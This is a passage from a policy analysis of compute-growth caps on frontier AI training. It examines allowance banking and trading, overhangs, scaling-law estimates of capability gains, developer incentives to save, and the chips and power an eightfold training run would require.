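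The bottom row is close to what happens without a cap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A regulator that held growth to a factor of four would slow the industry slightly and could allow banking with little harm, because when g is 4 the bank supplies only about 6% of the total increase, measured in orders of magnitude. A regulator that wanted a real slowdown would have more reason to forbid banking, since the bank's share is about a third when g is 1.585.

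Training compute can jump after a period of waiting even without a permit system. GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation, but Epoch AI noted that data centre construction had continued. Available computing was growing relative to the size of training runs, and Epoch AI thought that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

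People who study AI policy call this kind of stored potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it by how quickly leading developers could increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them. It compares two simple models of a developer that stops making larger runs for a while. In one, the developer then catches up immediately to where it would have been, and in the other, it resumes at its old rate and never makes up the lost time. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere between the two, partly because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

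The table's figures for waiting are upper limits. They hold only if the developer catches up completely, at least in the compute it uses, and a developer that came back after three years might well choose a smaller run.

AI Impacts also points out that an overhang does no harm under a stable rule that nobody can evade, because developers never get to use the overhang. The danger comes when a government suddenly repeals the limit or developers find a way around it. A right to save allowance would let a developer use the overhang lawfully, by making the large run on a date of its choosing while the cap was still in force.

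These results also depend on the unit in which the regulator records savings. Suppose it wants effective compute to rise by a factor of 1.585 a year, and training methods become twice as efficient every year. If it issues allowances in raw FLOP, it must cut them by about 21% a year, which makes g in the formula 0.79. Three years of allowances then total 3.85 times the final year's, and the excess grows without limit as more years are saved. Because the developer would use its saved operations with newer methods, its run would be 15.3 times its last one in effective compute, instead of 8.08 times.

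Recording savings in effective compute would remove this bonus, because a saved unit would permit fewer raw operations as methods improved. An allowance in units of electrical power, such as Bornstein and Bedi propose for inference, would have the same weakness as one in raw FLOP. In their scheme, the number of operations a company may perform is its allowance divided by the power each operation needs, so a saved megawatt would allow more computing whenever chips became more efficient.

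### Saving without a savings account

Making allowances expire on 31 December would not prevent this if the rule still set only a yearly total. The developer could spend its year 1 allowance on a model, keep the model, and continue training it with the allowances for years 2 and 3. By the end of year 3 the model would have received 8.08 units of training, the same as if the developer had saved its allowances. The increase would be less sudden, because there would be intermediate versions to inspect, with 1.58 units after year 1 and 4.10 after year 2. The developer might also get a worse model for its compute, because it would have to settle the design two years earlier.

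A run that crosses the new year raises a similar problem. Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. A nine-month run that began in mid-August would fall equally into two allowance years. If the developer could charge each half to the year in which it took place, and had enough chips, it could use all of the allowances for years 2 and 3 on a single run of 6.49, or 1.63 times the schedule for year 3, even without a banking clause. Charging the whole run to the year in which it ends would prevent this.

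Developers can also store compute in the form of training data. Many models learn partly from text that other models have produced, and generating this text takes a lot of computing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their chips to serve customers. It says one of the biggest weaknesses is that companies might generate training data early and save it for later. Larsen and Dean's own proposal would class generating and filtering data as capabilities work, so this work would at least count against a developer's allowance when it happened, but the developer could still use the finished data when training resumed.

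The total also has to cover more than the training of finished models, or developers could move work outside it. But a broad total also lets them make one run larger by using compute that would otherwise go to other research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute spending that went to the final runs behind released models. For OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating data, unreleased models and other research.

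If an allowance covered all of this work, a company with OpenAI's 2024 pattern could double the compute in its final runs by cutting everything else by about a tenth. That is nearly as much as three years of saving would add under the 0.2 OOM rate, and the company could do it immediately. The exact factor is uncertain because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations. Companies tend to use their chips more efficiently in final runs than in experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, leaving somewhat less compute to move into them. Developers also need experiments to find out what will work in the large run, which limits how much they can cut. Still, a yearly total that covers all research sets only a loose limit on any one model, whether or not the allowance expires.

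### Four ways to write the rule

Most of these difficulties disappear if the regulator limits each run directly. It can do so in several ways, which differ greatly in how they treat a developer that waits. In the table, growth is again 1.585 a year, and the developer made a run of size 1 in year 0 and then trained nothing until year 3.

| Rule | Largest run it may make in year 3 | Rise in the frontier that year if rivals kept to the schedule | Rise if every developer waited |
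|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly total that developers may save | 8.08 | 3.22 | 8.08 |
| Yearly limit on each run, with no saving | 3.98 | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| Limit of 1.585 times the developer's largest earlier run | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Savable total plus the yearly limit on each run | 3.98 | 1.58 | 3.98 |

A yearly limit on each run lets a developer catch up with the schedule but never get ahead of it. If at least one rival has trained at the limit every year, the frontier rises smoothly, and the late developer only catches up to it. If the whole industry pauses, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the frontier can still rise by 3.98 in one step when training resumes.

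Tying the limit to earlier runs removes both, since no run may exceed the developer's largest previous run by more than the permitted factor. In terms of the two models in AI Impacts, this rule forces a developer to resume at the old rate, whereas a yearly limit on each run lets it catch up. The rule must also set a time period for the permitted increase. Otherwise, a developer could make four runs in a year, each 1.585 times the size of the last, and end with one 6.31 times the size of its previous largest. Newcomers need a starting figure because they have no earlier run to multiply.

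The more serious drawback is that it penalizes developers for holding back. A developer that skipped two years would be permanently limited to about 40% of the training run size it could otherwise have reached. To keep up, it would have to train at the full limit every year, even when it had no use for the model or doubted that it was safe. A regulator could soften this by measuring from the largest earlier run by anyone. Developers that fell behind could then return to the frontier, which could still rise only by a factor of 1.585 at a time. But everyone would still lose a year of growth if the whole industry paused for a year, so somebody would have a reason to break the pause.

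One compromise is to let developers save unused growth instead of unused compute. For a developer that starts on schedule, this has the same effect as a yearly limit on the size of each run. Growth factors multiply, so a developer that uses none of its permitted growth in years 1 and 2 may train a run in year 3 that is 1.585 × 1.585 × 1.585, or 3.98, times the size of its starting run. A yearly limit would allow the same size. Saved compute adds up across the years, which would allow a run of 1.585 + 2.512 + 3.981, or 8.08, times the starting size. If OpenAI's 2023 proposal let unused growth carry over, frontier runs could catch up with the original growth path but could not exceed it. The two rules differ only for a developer that starts below the schedule. If its last run was half the permitted size, saved growth would keep it at half the scheduled size, while a yearly limit would let it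 catch up.

Letting developers save allowance while limiting the size of each run keeps some of the flexibility that makes banking attractive. A developer with 8.08 units in year 3 could make two runs of 3.98 units, with a little left over, but could not combine them into one. It could use its savings to train more models or run more experiments, which might still speed up its later progress by improving its methods.

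To enforce a limit on training runs, the regulator has to decide what counts as one run. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would add together the training of all the models that a developer combines into a single system, so joining two permitted models could break the limit. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the computing a project uses, including discarded attempts, data preparation and any larger model used as a teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs had improved V3. This kind of count also covers stored data and training done in instalments, because it includes all the computing behind a model, whatever year it took place.

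Models that exist before the rule starts need separate treatment. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training, but between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Counting their past training would forbid any further training, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training of these models. A growth cap that started below the existing frontier would need a similar provision. It would have to count the total of each model's later training, or developers could keep adding small amounts indefinitely.

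### Buying allowance instead of saving it

If training allowances were tradable, one developer could gather several in a single year. If N developers have equal allowances and one buys all the others, its run in year n can be N × gⁿ, or N times the schedule. Buying one equal rival's allowance doubles the run, which is almost exactly what three years of saving would do at 0.2 OOMs a year. Buying two rivals' allowances triples it, which is more than any amount of saving could do at that rate. The limit of g/(g − 1) on saving doesn't apply to trade, which is limited only by the number of willing sellers and the price they ask.

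Real developers would not have equal allowances. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading companies were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The central figures are about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These figures include computing used to serve customers, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

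If a regulator had divided training allowances in these proportions, OpenAI could have made a run 1.35 times larger by buying SpaceXAI's share, 1.68 times larger by buying Anthropic's, or 3.5 times larger by buying everyone's. A smaller company would have gained more relative to its own share. SpaceXAI, for example, would have had ten times its original allowance if it had bought the other four companies' shares. The three smallest allowances together would have exceeded OpenAI's by 60%, so the companies holding them could have overtaken OpenAI in one step by pooling them.

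The pool would be larger still if every organisation that runs AI chips received an allowance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so if allowances followed the same proportions, the total supply would be seven to ten times OpenAI's share. Most of the other users have no plans to train a frontier model and would presumably be glad to sell. Christoph would issue permits only for high-stakes training, which should keep the supply smaller, but his safety multiplier could allow a larger run. A developer that saved permits for three years and then earned a multiplier of 0.5 could use its 8.08 units for a run of 16.2.

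Trade lets one developer combine its own savings with those of others. Five equal developers that each saved for three years would together hold enough for a run about ten times the schedule. The developer that made the run would not need to have saved anything itself. It could spend its own allowance every year, stay at the frontier, and buy the savings of companies that had given up or fallen behind. A seller that no longer planned to train might also have chips to rent out, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX already rents computing to Anthropic and Google.

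A limit on each run would stop a buyer from using the pool on one model, as long as developers could not split the work under separate names. For this reason, Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would not count the training behind models that others have released openly, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much training was done. They suggest a possible exception for models that the same developer released shortly before, for example within six months.

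That exemption may be reasonable for deciding which models need closer supervision, but it would create a loophole in a growth cap. One company could train a model up to the limit and publish it, and a second company, with no contract with the first, could add a full allowance of its own. At the year 3 limit, the resulting model would contain nearly eight units of training, about as much as a three-year bank would allow. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would count the original training regardless of who paid for it, so the second company could add nothing until the limit rose.

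## How much capability a larger run buys

A developer that saved allowance for three years could train a model with 8.08 times the compute of its last one. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and the new model would gain about three doublings' worth of capability rather than become eight times as good. The size of that gain depends on the ability in question and on how far training methods have improved during the wait.

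### What each doubling adds

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Researchers call its error at this task the loss, and they have found that the loss falls smoothly as training runs get larger. They describe the relationship with a formula called a scaling law:

L = L₀ + A/Fᵇ

L is the loss, F is the number of FLOP used in training, and L₀ is the error that no amount of training can remove. A and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version of the formula in 2020, with b close to 0.05 and L₀ set to zero. With those values, 8.08 times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, while an ordinary yearly step of 1.58 times lowers it by about 2%. The percentage cut doesn't depend on the starting point, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by the same percentage as going from 10²⁶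 to 10²⁷.

It is hard to tell from a 10% cut in loss what a model will be able to do. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many different tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index and used it to estimate how capability rises with compute:

capability = k × ln F + m

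Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the return on compute, and m is higher when training methods are better. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained the same way. They got 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations of Llama models and 0.12 for a later one, with an average of 0.168.

Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the new one. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

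These figures are rough estimates of the capability gained from each increase in compute that saving could produce. The third column compares each gain with the recent progress of the best models, which have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Equivalent in recent frontier progress | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
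| 1.58 (one year's growth under the cap) | 1.8 | 1.6 months | 1.3 |
| 2.03 (the bank's excess over the schedule) | 2.8 | 2.4 months | 1.6 |
| 3.22 (the saver's run against its rivals' best) | 4.7 | 4.0 months | 2.1 |
| 8.08 (the saver's run against its own last one) | 8.4 | 7.2 months | 3.7 |

If the developer's last model could handle four-hour tasks, its new one could handle tasks of nearly 15 hours. The gain would be 6 points with the lowest of the three values of k and 10 points with the highest, instead of 8.4. Just under three points of the gain come from the right to save.

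Individual models can stray far from the average. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same amount of text, so their training compute was nearly proportional to their size. The middle model used about nine times as much compute as the smallest and scored 10 points higher. The largest used about six times as much as the middle one and scored only 3.5 points higher. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the smaller second gain may be noise, or returns may have been shrinking. The largest model used only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so applying these results to current frontier runs means extrapolating well beyond the data.

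### The jump in months of compute growth

If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year without a cap, the industry would take about 18 months to make the 8.08-fold jump and about 4 months to make an ordinary 1.58-fold step. At the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI now reports, these times would be about 16 months and 3.4 months.

Sixteen months of compute growth produces only about seven months of capability progress because frontier models have also improved for other reasons. At the average value of k, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore adds about 6 of the 14 points that the frontier gains each year, and better methods must account for the rest.

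### Better methods during the wait

Researchers would keep finding better ways to train models while the developer saved. If training efficiency multiplies by *a* each year, then after three years a given amount of compute does the work that *a*³ times as much did at the start, and the developer's step in effective compute is 8.08 × *a*³. If *a* is 3, that is 8.08 × 27, or about 218.

The newest estimate of *a* is somewhat lower, at about 2.5 a year, which makes the step about 126. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which combines four earlier estimates. The range for *a* is roughly 1.5 to 7.5, so the step could be anywhere from 27 to 3,400. The paper studies how efficiently AI could do AI research. Of the four estimates, the main one concerns the compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability, and the other three concern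 training.

Other researchers' estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach looked at a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants had to keep the size of the model and the training data the same, and efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Allowing for better use of data raised the figure to about 2.2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

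Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho warned that the guess might change from day to day. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked how quickly the smallest run able to match an existing level of capability has shrunk.

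| Estimate | Yearly gain, a | Three years of gains, a³ | Step in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data | 1.6 | 4.1 | 33 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 15.6 | 126 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216 | 1,700 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 | 8,100 |
| MIRI | 60 | 216,000 | 1.7 million |

The MIRI figure is the least suitable for a developer at the frontier, which cannot learn from stronger existing models the way developers that are catching up can.

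The value of a matters much less for the question of saving than it appears to in the last column, because better methods accumulate during the wait whether or not the developer can bank its allowance. Without banking, a developer that returned in year 3 could still use that year's allowance of 3.98 with the improved methods, for a step of about 62 at Tadepalli's rate. Banking doubles that step to 126, and would also double it at any other value of a.

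Rivals would have the new methods too. If they trained on schedule, their best model in year 2 would score nearly 16 on the same scale, so the saver would raise the frontier by a factor of 8 rather than 126. An ordinary year would raise it by a factor of 4. The frontier would therefore advance by about one and a half years' worth of progress in one year, compared with two and a half years' worth if methods did not improve. Rapid improvement in methods would also cut the saver's lead over the schedule from 18 months to about six, because others would reach the saver's level sooner.

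This calculation assumes that growth in compute and improvements in methods are independent, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach also worked on, experimentally compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. At the scale of 2023's frontier runs, the switch to the Transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gained over the period. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old ideas that help more as runs get larger.

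If so, a cap on compute would also slow the measured improvement in methods, because developers would have fewer large runs that could benefit from them. A saver's large run would gain a little more than the formula implies. But Gundlach found no strong effect of this kind among the newer techniques in the training contest, and the original experiments used runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

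### Where compute and capability come apart

Compute is a good guide to capability when runs differ enormously in size. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models, and the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. They estimate that a model that answers half the questions correctly would get 67% with 8.08 times the compute and 54% with 1.58 times.

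Compute is a much poorer guide to differences between individual models. It explained only about a third of the variation in scores across the whole sample. Even among models from the same company, after allowing for release date, the most efficient models got about 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient. That gap is several times larger than the effect of a three-year bank, so a developer could spend its saved allowance on a run that went badly and end up with no better model than it had before.

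A newer model can also be more capable despite using less training compute. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It put more effort into post-training a smaller model. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from its main body of text and train it further on selected examples and tasks. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI. At the average value of k, gaining 12 points from compute alone would have taken a run about 20 times as large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements in post-training roughly triple efficiency every year, on top of the gains from earlier stages.

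Some of these improvements depend on computing that a training allowance would not count. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from the computing they use at run time. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, and one of them, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points higher than the best model from that June. Models without this kind of reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so the frontier gained about 13 months of progress in 12 weeks. The margin of error is wide, but this probably raised the frontier more than the saver's run would, and it came from a new method rather than an unusually large run.

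Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the original training compute. If regulators counted only the new model's own training, a developer could use its allowance many times more effectively by distilling. Counting the larger model's training as well, as Casper and colleagues propose, would solve most of the problem, but only when the regulator knows which model was used.

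*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if methods keep improving, training a dangerous model could eventually take too little computing for a government to monitor. A ban on saving allowances would remove one cause of sudden jumps in capability, but developers could still produce them in other ways.

### Smooth averages and uneven abilities

A steady rise in the index can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models a system's expected score on a test as

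score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α determines how quickly scores rise once a system gets close to that difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the tests in the index, are equally difficult by this measure, but α is 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. When a system's ECI rises from 140 to 150, slightly more than the gain from an eightfold run, its expected score on WeirdML goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI it goes from 25% to 72%. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would think that a new ability had suddenly appeared.

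Models also differ in what they are good at. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and scored 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gap between Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of frontier progress. High scores also do not always mean that a model does ordinary work well. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

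### A measured jump in hacking ability

The best-studied recent jump came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, and called it a leap forward in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example to run unauthorised code. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was two or three months ahead.

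The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

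The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that progress varied by task. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model continued the existing trend of improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles but did significantly better on simulated multi-step attacks.

There was hardly any jump in general ability. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 162.5 on the ECI, about half a point above the trend. A regulator relying on this general index would have seen nothing unusual. The score might understate the model's abilities, though, because the public version had extra safeguards.

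It is unclear how much of Mythos's jump in ability came from a larger run. Epoch AI measured the jump without separating the effects of size and better training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the earlier trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. He thought the real break was that developers could increase the size of their models again. If he is right, the case of Mythos is fairly close to that of a developer that makes an unusually large run after a period of restraint.

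Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend in exploiting flaws. That is about three times the lead that a three-year bank of saved allowance would give an average ability, because the bank's excess over the schedule is worth about 2.4 months. A modest general gain from saved allowance could therefore still include a large gain in one dangerous skill. An 8.08-fold run would also bring a gain of seven months, but that gain is measured from the developer's own last model, so it should not be matched with Mythos Preview's lead over its trend.

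### Predicting what a run will produce

Developers can predict the loss of a large run quite accurately. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Extrapolating over an eightfold increase is easy by comparison. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using runs with at most one thousandth of the compute. But it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of judgement, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

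Forecasts of general ability from past trends have also done reasonably well. A trend that Epoch AI fitted to leading models up to June 2026 predicted a score of about 165.5 in early or mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The margin of error is still large compared with the effect of saving allowances. For a leading model released on 9 June, the 90% interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9. That is 8 points wide, nearly as much as the expected gain from an 8.08-fold run, and the width grows to 10 points by the end of December. These forecasts also assume that developers keep releasing models at the usual pace, so they would be less reliable for a developer that had trained nothing for three years.

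Testing a model before it is finished can help, but Mythos Preview shows the risk of relying on early tests. An early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, and some outside commentators underestimated the model because they had seen only the early version's results.

Jumps can be hard to recognise even after release. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress to see how soon their index would detect it. With realistic noise, detection took two to three months when every developer sped up, and longer when only a quarter of the models did. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed.

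## Whether developers would save allowance and could spend it at once

Letting developers save allowance leads to a large training run only if some developer wants to save and later has enough chips to use what it saved. Firms save carbon permits mainly because they expect permits to become scarcer. Under a growth cap, developers get more allowance every year, which seems to remove that motive.

### When saving pays

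As with carbon, saving a permit pays only if its price rises faster than the interest rate. Suppose that firms together spend a certain budget on permits each year, whatever the price, so that the price is the budget divided by the number of permits. If the budget changes by a factor w each year and the supply by a factor g, the price changes by w/g. At an interest rate of r, saving pays when

w/g > 1 + r

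Suppose the interest rate is 10%. If a carbon cap shrinks by 10% a year and the budget stays the same, the price rises by 11% a year, slightly more than the interest rate, so saving is barely profitable. If an AI allowance grows by a factor of 1.585 a year, saving is profitable only if the budget grows by more than 74% a year. With budget growth of only 30%, the price would fall by 18% a year, and developers would do best to use their allowance as it arrived.

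Demand has recently been growing much faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. If budgets for allowance grew at that rate, the price would more than double every year, and few other investments could match that return. A growth cap far below what developers want therefore encourages saving, just as a shrinking carbon cap does. If the allowance grew fourfold a year, the price would fall by an eighth each year even with budgets growing 3.5-fold, and nobody would save for profit. So developers have the most reason to save under strict caps, which are also the caps under which saved allowance adds most to a training run.

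Price alone would not make developers spend all their saved allowance at once. As they save, less allowance is available today, so today's price rises until waiting earns no more than the interest rate. Suppose the rule lasts three years, after which all allowances expire. With the same 3.5-fold yearly growth in budgets and prices rising 10% a year, the industry's use would grow about 3.2-fold a year (3.5/1.1). Of the 8.08 units in total, developers would use 0.56 in year 1, 1.80 in year 2 and 5.72 in year 3. Use would grow twice as fast as the schedule and be 44% above it in year 3, but it would be spread over all three years.

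Sulphur permits followed a similar pattern. From 1995 to 1999, power companies in the US Acid Rain Program received about 38.1 million permits and used 26.4 million, because a much tighter cap was coming in 2000. They used the rest gradually. The economists Ellerman and Montero studied the program's first eight years and judged the saving reasonably efficient. They found no support for the common fear that firms would use their saved permits all at once.

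China's carbon market is a rough test of whether firms also save allowances when the supply can grow. It had no absolute cap, because firms received allowances in proportion to their output, and S&P Global reports that the emissions it covered rose from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024. Companies still hoarded enough allowances for the government to restrict how many they could carry over. One set of rules limited this to 60% of a company's surplus, according to S&P Global. A later plan for three industrial sectors lets a company keep 100,000 allowances plus 1.5 for every one it sells, according to ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets. A company with a million spare allowances would have to sell 360,000 to keep the other 640,000.

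These companies may have been hoarding because they expected stricter rules, so the case does not prove that firms save when supply grows permanently. The remedy would also suit AI badly, because it makes savers sell, and a single developer could buy everything they sold and use it on one training run.

### Waiting in a race

A power station gets about the same amount of electricity from a permit in any year. A developer that divides its allowance among three runs gets three models, and customers mostly want the best one. So developers, unlike power companies, have a reason to concentrate their allowance.

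The developer falls behind while it saves its allowance. Its large run then puts it at most 18 months ahead of the schedule, or about six if methods keep improving. Spending two years behind to get six months ahead is a poor trade for a company that depends on selling access to its models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company with an outdated model would miss such growth.

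OpenAI may have chosen speed over size when it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A larger effort would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, though, and the case covers only one developer's decision, made when no cap was in force.

Saving makes more sense if there is a very large prize for being first to some level of capability. Suppose that level takes a training run of a certain size, measured against each developer's run in year 0:

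| Run needed to win | Steady developer gets there in | Three-year saver gets there in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | year 1 | year 3 |
| 2.5 | year 2 | year 3 |
| 3.9 | year 3 | year 3 |
| 6 | year 4 | year 3 |
| 8 | year 5 | year 3 |
| 9 | year 5 | year 5 |

The saver wins only if the necessary size is between 3.98 and 8.08. Below that range, it ties or loses. Just above it, a saver that has already used its saved allowance has no advantage, although it could have won in year 4 by waiting another year. Because abilities are hard to predict from compute, a developer would have to guess the necessary size.

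If waiting would cost a company $10 billion in profit in each of years 1 and 2, and the company thinks saving has a 10% chance of winning it a prize it would otherwise lose, saving is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than $200 billion. Someone who expected the leading AI system to take over much of the economy might think that gamble well worth taking, but someone who expected ordinary competition to continue would not. A government could find the gamble more attractive than a company would, because a government does not depend on selling models in the meantime.

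If the regulator published each developer's balance, rivals would see a large run coming and might start saving too. That would remove the first saver's advantage and make the eventual jump in the frontier larger. Rivals might instead try to buy allowance on the market, or press the regulator to cancel the saved allowance, and the risk of cancellation gives developers a reason to spend early.

There is hardly any direct evidence on which of these effects would be stronger. No regulator has issued training allowances, so nobody has observed how much developers would pay for them or how long they would hold them. The one-year model from Bornstein and Bedi cannot answer this question either. The most likely behaviour is probably partial saving, in which a developer keeps releasing models and saves some of its allowance. The decisive gamble is less likely, but a regulator worried about sudden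 jumps has to plan for it.

### Chips for an eightfold run

An allowance is only a right to compute. To use it, the developer also needs chips, and the number depends on the size of the run F, the speed s that each chip sustains in practice, and the time t:

chips = F/(s × t)

Suppose the first run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice as much as Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 290,000 chips. A run 8.08 times as large needs about 2.3 million.

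The assumed speed is close to what an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured 3.68 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for each H100 while training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 reached 10.5 × 10¹⁴ and 12.3 × 10¹⁴. With those speeds, the numbers of chips are:

| Chip | First run, 100 days | Eightfold run, 100 days | Eightfold run, 270 days |
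|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 290,000 | 2.3 million | 870,000 |
| H100 | 310,000 | 2.5 million | 940,000 |
| GB200 | 110,000 | 890,000 | 330,000 |
| GB300 | 94,000 | 760,000 | 280,000 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the tests used only 256 of the newer chips and 1,024 H100s. A run on several hundred thousand chips would lose more time to breakdowns and to moving data between machines.

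Power is a separate limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server needs 1,944 watts for each GB300, and other computing equipment adds about 14%. The 760,000 chips would therefore need about 1.7 gigawatts before cooling. In November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1.04 gigawatts, also before cooling. Three sites due for completion in 2028 should exceed 1.7 gigawatts, and the largest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3.

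Extending the run to 270 days cuts the GB300s to about 280,000 and their power to roughly 0.6 gigawatts, which any of the three largest existing sites could supply. But a developer that starts earlier has to begin with older methods and chips. If both together improve at a continuous rate q, a run of length t that must finish on a fixed date gets useful work in proportion to

t × e^(−qt)

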